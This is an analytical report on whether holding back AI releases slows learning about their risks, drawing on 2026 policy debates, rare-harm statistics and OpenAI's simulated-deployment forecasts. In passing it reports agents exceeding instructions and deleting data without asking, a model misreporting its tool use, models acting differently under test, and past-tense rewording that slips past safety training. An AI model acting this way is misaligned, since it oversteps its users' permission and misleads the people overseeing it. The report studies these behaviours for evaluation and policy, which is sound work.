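# Does Precautionary Restriction of AI Deployment Slow Learning About Actual AI Risks?

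## What the dispute is about

Precautionary restriction of AI deployment means withholding an AI system, or limiting who may use it, before anyone has shown that it does harm. Governments may require or request such limits, and developers sometimes impose them on themselves. The usual reason is that nobody yet knows how dangerous the system is, and a delay gives people time to find out. Critics argue that the delay can defeat this purpose, because many risks of a general-purpose technology appear only when large numbers of people put it to their own uses.

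The dispute became practical in 2026. In April, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's large jump in capabilities. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the government asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to give GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that by late September OpenAI was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own researchers' concerns.

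OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which announced the June preview, says that benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and gives that uncertainty as a reason for releasing in phases. It adds that no evaluation can represent every real-world workflow, and that the preview would help the company find out whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. It also objects to government control of access as a long-term default. Critics of caution cite the same limits of testing as a reason to let people use a model.

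### The terms

In this report, deployment means making an AI system available for real use, whether to the public, to selected customers or inside the company that built it. This definition is broader than everyday usage, and it includes Anthropic's decision to give eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others access to Mythos Preview through *Project Glasswing*, a programme for securing critical software. Training, the computation that produces a model, comes earlier and can be restricted separately.

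An ex ante restriction is a limit that applies before harm has been shown, such as a ban, a licence, a required test or a cap on users. Ex post remedies, such as lawsuits, fines and recalls, apply only after there is evidence of damage.

Exposure is how many people use a system and for how long. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each month. In a month, a thousand testers would almost certainly see no cases, while a hundred million customers would suffer about a hundred. Both sides of the dispute can appeal to exposure because the larger group provides evidence of the risk through harm to its own members.

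The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, limits this to cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In the strong form, the developer must show safety first. A 2024 bill in the Hawaii Legislature applied the strong form to AI. It would have put the burden of proof on whoever wants to innovate, and would have required regulation of any substantial possible risk, even where the evidence is speculative. *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, reproduces the key passage. Reason took it as a demand to prove that a product will never harm anyone anywhere, but this overstates the bill, which refers to substantial risks and to a balance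 with innovation.

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires proof of safety before a system is used. If part of that proof can come only from use, no developer can comply. The weak form avoids this problem because it permits protective measures under uncertainty and leaves open what evidence should end them.

### A scale of restrictions

"Restriction" covers measures with very different effects on what people can learn. The table runs from the most severe to the mildest.

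| Restriction | What it demands of the developer | Who uses the system meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Keep the system off the market, or withdraw it | Nobody within the ban's reach |
| Licence | Wait until an authority approves | Nobody before approval |
| Required test | Complete set tests before release | Nobody until the tests end |
| User cap | Admit only a limited group | The chosen group |
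| Reporting duty | Disclose tests and report incidents | Anyone who wants to |

The strictest restrictions stop all evidence from use, so knowledge can grow only through laboratory work or experience with other systems. The mildest, a reporting duty, may add to knowledge because it improves the public record of incidents while leaving exposure unchanged. Whether restriction slows learning therefore depends on which restriction is meant. A user cap is harder to classify because it allows some use, but only by customers whom the developer or the government has picked, and who may not behave as the public would.

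Each step on the scale has advocates or examples. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, wants an approval system like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medicines, according to Shibu (2026) in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, floated a similar licence earlier in the year and met resistance from industry and colleagues, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed required tests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model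 that failed, which brings the plan close to a licence. The transparency laws that Anthropic backed in California and New York are at the bottom of the scale.

How long a restriction lasts matters as much as its type. The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reported the public release on 9 July, 13 days later. By Amodei's figures, a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process. In about half that time, by his account, AI models went from hardly producing one sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI developers. A two-week delay can lose at most two weeks of evidence from use, but a delay as long as drug approval would outlast the model and several of its successors.

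A rule's wording also doesn't settle how much it restricts in practice. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites companies to submit unreleased models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The order is voluntary, and Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes a clause that bars reading it as authorizing mandatory licensing. Ten days later, though, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

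The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both concluded that the administration's steps amount to a de facto licensing regime. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes federal vetting, points to a similar shift in China, where a light duty to register algorithms after deployment became a licensing requirement once regulators began to withhold approval.

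### Two questions

Two questions run through the dispute, and people often answer one as if it settled the other.

The first question is factual, and concerns whether a restriction reduces what people learn about a system's risks and how much it slows them down. Relevant evidence includes which failures testers found before release, which ones only users found, how quickly they came to light, and what researchers did with the time a delay gave them. The answer may well differ between risks, because a laboratory can test whether a model writes working attack code but can hardly test how the model affects employment.

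The second question is about policy. If a restriction does reduce what people learn about AI risks, is that loss a good enough reason not to restrict? The answer depends on the size of the possible harm, the benefits people go without, the chance of undoing a mistake, and the option value of waiting (the value of keeping a choice open until more is known). Someone can accept that holding a model back means everyone learns less and still want it held back, because they think the harm from releasing it would outweigh the knowledge gained.

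In remarks that the advocacy group Encode reproduces, Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, makes the factual claim that laboratory testing can reveal only so much about a general-purpose technology that people will use in many different settings. From this he draws the policy conclusion that government approval before release would create a false sense of security. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* similarly argues that developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate failures such as hallucination, so a government certificate of safety would mean little. That may be right, but a supporter of precaution can start from the same premise and reach a different conclusion, since a product whose failures nobody can predict should, on the face of it, be released slowly.

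Some objections to restriction do not depend on whether it slows learning about AI risks, so answering that question would neither prove nor refute them. AEI also argues that compliance costs burden start-ups more than established companies. The James Madison Institute fears that a government that controls whether a laboratory can earn revenue can extract concessions from it.

### From Collingridge to the pause letter

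The problem is older than today's AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that change is slow and expensive. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser give an example of this early difficulty in foreseeing effects in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. When steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour, but they neglected the danger of boiler explosions, which did happen.

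The dilemma does not favour either camp, since it is a reason to avoid both rules based on guesses and waiting for certainty. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a blunter case for trial and error in 1988, and opponents of AI regulation still quote him.

The modern dispute took shape in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and to spend the time on shared safety protocols. The proposed pause applied to training, although critics have often treated the letter as a call to stop releases. During the pause, GPT-4 would have stayed in public use, and evidence about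 it would have kept coming in. But there would have been no evidence from laboratory tests or public use about stronger models, because nobody would have trained them.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, discusses a study by the economist Joshua Gans, who took the letter as a basic application of the precautionary principle and asked what people could learn during a pause. Gans thinks misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess until AI is deployed in the market. If a pause teaches people nothing about such harms, they have little reason to pause unless they are very worried. Gans adds that this argument is weaker if society cannot reverse the rollout, because what people learn may then be of no use.

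*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that extra time would have been of little use in 2023 but is worth having now. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong and why. Like Gans, Amodei judges a delay by how much people can learn during it. However, Amodei wants to slow the improvement of capabilities, and models already in use would stay in use.

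### Who stands where

Since 2023 the demands have grown firmer. Amodei writes that the form of the risks was too unclear for binding law in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic supported transparency rules first. By June 2026 Amodei was asking for power to block or reverse releases, and by September for a slower pace across the industry. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. OpenAI went further for a time, pausing training of its most advanced models in September after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, Beaumont reported. None of this amounts to support for a general halt, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Karpf also wants regulation but distrusts who is asking for it, and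 questions why the company winning the race should set its speed.

The opponents also disagree among themselves. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would treat algorithms as innocent until proven guilty and rely on existing law when harm occurs. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a chartered engineer who blogs under the pseudonym prof serious (2026) accepts codes, standards and criminal sanctions wherever a failure has a credible technical basis. The engineer objects to rules for speculative harms, which can obstruct the experiments needed to understand risk, and proposes public investment in detecting harm early and intervening quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment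 Institute, they group it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which people kept under control.

Writing in The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the choice between acting now and waiting. They argue that waiting is itself a decision, like letting pollution run its course before cleaning up, and that a first rule does harm mainly when nobody can revise it. They want regulators to collect evidence continuously and change the rules as it comes in. They admit that this is difficult, because agreement on a rule is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to stay in force even after new evidence gives reason to change them.

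## Testing before release and learning from use

How much knowledge we lose by restricting deployment depends on where that knowledge would have come from. Testing before release gathers evidence without real use, through evaluations (set tasks with scored answers), attacks by invited experts and controlled trials. Learning from use gathers evidence that only people's use of the system can produce. In learning by waiting, evidence arrives as time passes, whatever the scale of use. Economists use slightly different categories. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning by doing and learning by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses "lab learning" for any knowledge that comes with time and needs no adoption, which covers both testing and waiting.

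### What each source can find

Testing before release works best for direct effects and for dangers people have already thought of. For example, testers can ask a model for help with a pathogen in ten thousand wordings and count how many replies would be useful. But somebody has to think of each test, so a danger nobody has imagined usually stays hidden until after release.

After release, people use a model for purposes the developer never considered, and other companies modify it and build on it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, points out in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that further training on a few hostile examples can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. Tests of the original model are then of little use for judging the altered one. CFG therefore wants governments to intervene before anyone develops the most dangerous systems.

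Attackers also adapt, so testing before release can cover known kinds of attack but not methods invented later to get around new defences. One known kind is feeding malicious instructions to AI tools, which the security company CrowdStrike counted at more than ninety organisations in 2025. Developers do test for these attacks, so *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which cites CrowdStrike's count, goes too far in calling them invisible to testing before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes that model's tests and safeguards, gives results for 1,810 attacks of this type. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

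Other effects appear only when many people use a system at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared by more than a hundred experts with backing from over 30 countries and international bodies, notes that a few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all of them. A trial with a few thousand people might reveal the fault, but it could not show what happens when hospitals and banks encounter it on the same day.

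However, people can learn from use only if someone monitors it. Without monitoring, a harm could occur in millions of conversations unnoticed. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they run for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that 9% of small firms do. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that independent researchers have little access to real conversations, and that few studies follow people who use chatbots over long periods.

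Delaying a model's release produces knowledge only if researchers use the time to learn, for example by examining the model, writing better tests or following people who use its predecessor. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for stronger evidence may leave society vulnerable. In that dilemma, governments delay rules while AI systems stay in use, which is the opposite of delaying a release.

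Some evidence comes only from use over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people have adopted the technology. Suppose that relying on a chatbot takes two years to weaken a pupil's writing. Researchers would find nothing after a month, even among a hundred million pupils, but they might see the effect clearly if they followed a few thousand for two years. For slow harms, then, a fast and wide release doesn't help researchers detect the harm any sooner than a small one, and it exposes far more people in the meantime.

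### The arithmetic of rare harms

The usual argument for learning from use concerns harms too rare for tests to catch reliably. If a harm affects 1 user in 50,000, a test on 3,000 people has only about a 6% chance of showing at least one case. Each person has a 49,999 in 50,000 chance of escaping the harm, so the chance that all 3,000 escape is that fraction raised to the power of 3,000, or about 94%.

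To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, testers need enough people that the chance of seeing none falls to 5%:

(1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is n ≈ 150,000, fifty times the size of the original test.

Statisticians use the same calculation in reverse to interpret a test that found nothing. If no cases appear among n people, the true rate p could still be above zero, and its 95% upper limit is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the approximation is known as the rule of three. A test that finds no cases among 3,000 people therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Among a hundred million users, a harm just below that rate would affect nearly 100,000 people.

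Both calculations assume that the people in the test resemble the people who will use the system. Suppose the average risk of 1 in 50,000 falls entirely on the 2% of users who are in a mental health crisis, for whom the risk is 1 in 1,000. A test of 3,000 people from that group would have a 95% chance of producing at least one case, while a test of healthy volunteers would produce none. Testers who know which users are at risk can therefore learn from 3,000 people what would otherwise take 150,000, although ethics may forbid recruiting them and the testers may have to simulate such users instead. Testers who don't know which users are at risk must sample from all users and would still need about 150,000 people.

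The argument from rare harms is also weaker for AI than for most products, because much of what testers want to know concerns the model's replies, and a computer can generate hundreds of thousands of those without exposing anyone. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the rule of three to replies: in 100,000 sampled conversations, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Testers can therefore often sample enough replies to detect rare failures in what a model writes. They cannot do the same for later effects on the people who read those replies, so the argument still applies in full to those effects.

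### Why large numbers are not enough

Seeing a harm helps only if people can tell that the system caused it. That is easy when the harm is unusual, and much harder when the harm is already common and the system makes it slightly more frequent.

Suppose 1 person in 1,000 suffers some harm each year anyway, and the system raises the rate by 10%, to 1.1 in 1,000. Researchers have to compare users with non-users, and the number they need in each group is approximately

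n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0011. The 1.96 comes from 5% significance, a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The required sample is roughly 1.6 million people in each group.

Among 1.6 million non-users there would be about 1,600 cases, and among as many users about 1,760. By chance alone, the difference between two such counts typically varies by about 58. The gap of 160 is just under three times that, which is what researchers need to be reasonably sure of detecting the increase in risk. The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a doubling of the risk would take only about 23,500 people in each group, while detecting a 5% increase would take about 6.4 million.

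A popular AI service has enough users for any of these studies, but it may lack a suitable comparison group. Without one, if cases among a hundred million users rose 10%, from 100,000 to 110,000, no doctor or company would notice the extra cases scattered among them. The comparison group must also be similar to the users. If lonely people are more likely to take up a companion chatbot, its users will show more depression than non-users even if the chatbot has no effect. A larger sample would make this misleading result look more precise without correcting it.

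The best way to get a fair comparison is to choose at random who gets the system first. If that isn't possible, researchers can compare similar regions that receive it at different times. A developer who releases to everyone on the same day can do neither. So some restrictions could increase what people learn from use, provided somebody collects data on both groups and the people still waiting are comparable to those with access, which is not the case when the developer hand-picks its first partners.

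### How well tests of AI predict behaviour in use

The *International AI Safety Report* finds an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in real-world use. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a growing consensus across jurisdictions that the gap exists. The *International AI Safety Report* gives three main reasons for the gap.

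Testing before release can miss risks for three reasons. First, many benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with scores) don't measure what they claim to. For example, a model can reach the right answer on a multiple-choice test by a shortcut. Second, good scores often fail to predict behaviour. Researchers found that training models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In a medical setting, models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Third, nobody can foresee every way a model might fail. For example, rewording a harmful request in the past tense could get it past a model's safety training.

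Researchers found the warm models' errors in an experiment, with no public release, although the report takes these models as a sign that some harms surface only during deployment. Whoever discovered the past-tense trick could also have done so before release. Both cases show that the standard tests were too narrow. The medical example is better evidence for learning from use because it comes from real interactions.

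Much of the gap seems to be of this repairable kind. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the performance of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API, which software and most testers use, and through the chat window, which the public uses. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as that between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports larger shifts, of about 5 to 20 percentage points in measured safety, when testers changed the format of the test. The gap can also go in opposite directions for safety and capability, so no fixed correction would remove it. Testers can deal with both problems before release by testing the actual product in every form in which people will use it.

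*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), which looks at education, healthcare, software and other fields, finds that a good overall score can hide failures among novices, minority groups and users in unfamiliar settings. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Tests built from real conversations

If tests fail because they differ so much from real use, one answer is to build them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The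 share of bad replies served as a forecast, which the team checked after release by measuring the same share in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares simulated deployment with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For forbidden content whose real frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7, about as many as expected by chance. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result makes sense because prompts chosen for their difficulty show how a model behaves in hard cases and give little information about how common a behavior is in actual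 use. The simulation's typical error in predicted frequency was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 it might predict 15 or about 7.

However, the simulation did only slightly better than the simpler method of assuming that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on the overall score. It beat the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, but nobody knows for certain before release which categories those will be.

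The team filed its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and filed a second set in April, after the release but before looking at the results. The first set's advantage over the difficult prompts could easily have been luck (p = 0.13, the probability of an advantage at least that large if neither method were better). In the final version, after the team had corrected errors in its data, the advantage just met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as confirmation.

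The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The team traced most of this gap to differences between its simulation and the live software. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering may solve much of the problem. The method's main success involved the same behavior, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. A retrospective test showed that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before that model's release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior.

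Rarity is harder to overcome. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Finding an unfamiliar kind of failure also takes more than one sighting. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a limit of about 0.4 per 100,000 for the lowest rate at which a failure is likely to be seen at least once. The team assumed that its search would recognise a new misbehaviour only after ten sightings, and wanted to be confident of catching any of up to ten new kinds, which raised the limit to nearly 3 per 100,000. Sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards could lower these limits.

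Replaying old conversations with a new model would not help with new uses. Those conversations contain what people asked of the old model, and a model with new abilities attracts new requests. The recorded user also cannot react to the new replies, so testers cannot see whether users become attached to the model, follow its bad advice or learn how to get around its refusals.

Simulation is even harder for agents, which are models that act through tools such as code and databases. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could do damage during the test, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. For GPT-6 Astra, the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The difference is too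 large to put down to chance. Ordinary use often lacks a comparison group like this.

However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The company treats the result mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because outside customers use the model differently.

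All these tests depend on earlier use, and they become less accurate the less it resembles current use. Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report that the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat, a modest loss of accuracy for conversations two or three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so its age is only part of the explanation.

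Holding back one model for a few weeks should do little damage to tests of this kind, because people keep using its predecessor and producing new conversations. Restricting the first system of a new type does more damage, because no earlier conversations show how people will use it.

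## The argument that restriction costs evidence, premise by premise

Critics of restriction often summarize their case by saying that nobody can know what a system does until people use it. That sentence combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. The full argument has five premises.

1. Testing before release cannot find some important harms.
2. Wide use brings these harms to light, because someone is looking, investigators can trace the cause, and the finding reaches the people who decide.
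3. People can limit and undo the harm done before discovery.
4. A restriction removes this evidence, and nothing replaces it.
5. The evidence changes what developers and regulators do.

The factual claim that restriction slows learning needs premises 1, 2 and 4. If tests found every important harm, wide use would reveal no others. If harm went unnoticed in wide use, restriction would not reduce what people learn. If another source supplied the same evidence, restriction would change only where people got it. The factual claim does not depend on what officials do with the findings, or on whether anyone can undo the harm, since people can learn a great deal from harm they cannot undo.

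The policy conclusion that deployment should not be restricted also needs premises 3 and 5, because evidence that arrives after permanent damage is too late for the victims, and it protects no one unless somebody acts on it. Even if all five premises hold, someone still has to weigh the benefits against the harm.

The premises also have to hold for the same harm, so testing must miss it and deployment must reveal it. Users quickly notice when a chatbot invents a legal case, but testers can catch that too. Tests would miss a 10% rise in depression among a chatbot's users, but deployment wouldn't reveal it either without a comparison group. The argument is strongest for harms that are rare or unforeseen but unmistakable once they occur.

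### Trial and error, from Wildavsky to OpenAI

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts trial and error with "trial without error", a policy of allowing nothing new until someone has shown it to be harmless. Wildavsky thought this policy would make people less safe, because the same drug or machine usually brings both dangers and protections. A society that refuses the dangers also goes without the protections, and it never finds out which dangers were real. Wildavsky therefore favours resilience, the ability to cope with trouble after it appears, over anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent it. He reserves anticipation for dangers that people can predict well and know how to counter.

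Part of this case doesn't depend on whether restriction slows learning. If a medical AI would save lives, withholding it means more people die, even if researchers learn just as much without it.

Wildavsky also had in mind trials in which many separate decision-makers each take a small risk, and everyone can use their small errors as warnings of larger ones. Releasing a model to 100 million people on one day is a different kind of trial. Suppose a harm strikes 1 user in 50,000 each month, one victim in ten reports it, and investigators need ten reports to recognise it. About 100 people are then harmed before the problem is discovered, however many users there are. That takes a month with 5 million users and about a day and a half with 100 million. The larger release therefore reveals the harm sooner, but if the repair takes another month, it adds about 2,000 victims during that time, while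 the smaller one adds about 100.

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1980, writing about nuclear power, that trial and error suits only cases where errors will be small and people can recognise and correct them quickly. Those conditions correspond closely to premises 2 and 3. Wildavsky replied that nobody can guarantee small errors in advance, so Goodin's test brings back the demand for proof that trial and error was meant to replace. This reply works against a demand for certainty, but it is weaker against someone who has specific grounds for expecting a large error.

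Adam Thierer turned this outlook into a rule for technology policy in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). The default is to allow experiments with new technologies and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Thierer allows some precaution where the threatened harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Requiring the harm to be immediate excludes slow harms, which are also the ones that wide use takes longest to reveal.

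OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that releasing weaker systems first lets the company and society adapt, and avoids having only one chance to get a powerful system right. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, published two months later, added that laboratory research cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. In 2025 Altman said that the way to address the risks is to ship and learn, which he described at the TED conference that April as getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low.

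Much of the argument depends on that qualification. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explains that it once expected a sudden jump to highly capable AI, which would have made it sensible to treat early models with exaggerated caution. It now expects a continuous series of systems, in which people make the next one safe by learning from the current one. The doctrine therefore assumes that lessons from one model carry over to the next. This seems right for common kinds of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's forecasting exercise, the previous model's rate of misbehaviour predicted the new model's rate almost as well as simulation did. The assumption is less safe for abilities that the previous model lacked.

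Altman also conceded in his 2023 essay that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly. OpenAI held back models in 2026, which is consistent with that concession. Someone who quotes "ship and learn" to oppose every restriction is therefore claiming more than OpenAI did.

### Use inside the company

Premise 4 is open to the objection that a ban on public release doesn't stop the developer's own staff from using the model, which is also deployment. Critics of restriction defend this premise less than the others, perhaps because it seems obvious that nobody can learn anything from an unused model.

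Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. One option under discussion is to keep the most advanced models for internal use only.

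Internal use produces evidence, so premise 4 is false if it means that all learning stops. Mills reports that some of the industry's worst safety incidents involved unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers learned from that incident without the model being released to the public. The incident also shows that a model kept inside a company can harm people outside it, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

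Limiting a model to internal use changes the kind of evidence it produces and who sees it. An engineer who lets an agent rewrite training code will find out whether it deletes files without asking, but will learn nothing about how the model affects a lonely sixteen-year-old or a patient deciding whether to see a doctor. Internal use may also take place under different conditions. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with leading researchers at both companies, say developers have often not applied safeguards to models in internal use. People who use a model without its safeguards learn about the model, but little about the product the public would get.

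Doctors, journalists, courts and independent researchers can all examine a model that is on sale, but they depend on the company or on leaks to learn about one that is not. For instance, Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, takes figures on Anthropic's internal use from a leaked investor letter. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

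Restrictions are only partly to blame, because developers have their own reasons to keep models internal. Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology and history, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow even without new restrictions. When progress speeds up, a three-month lag means a larger difference in ability. A public release also takes work that doesn't improve the next model, such as building safeguards, arranging cloud services and training for tasks like slide design. Companies may fear a political reaction if each release threatens another group of jobs, and they may expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling their current models.

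Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, roughly measured the gap by comparing Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The average gap was about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 points counting the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable. A government order forced that withdrawal, so restricting access did widen the gap, but most of the gap existed without it.

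Outsiders could recover some of the lost evidence. Amodei wants the law to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. His plan would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents. These measures are suited to finding out whether a model obeys instructions or deceives its monitors, but they can't supply evidence about members of the public who never use the model.

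Under Amodei's plan, the government could also stop a company from using a restricted model internally, but this would end the evidence from internal use. If the government restricted only public release, the company could keep learning from the model, but the public could not check what the company had learned.

### Amodei's waiting period and Patel's amendment

The most important internal use is research on the next model. For years, AI companies have used models to write code, filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants a slower pace through this stage but rejects a complete stop, arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Amodei writes that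 Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

One of the essay's five principles for legislation is a speed limit. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make this period much longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes and welcomes the proposal but wants a longer initial period.

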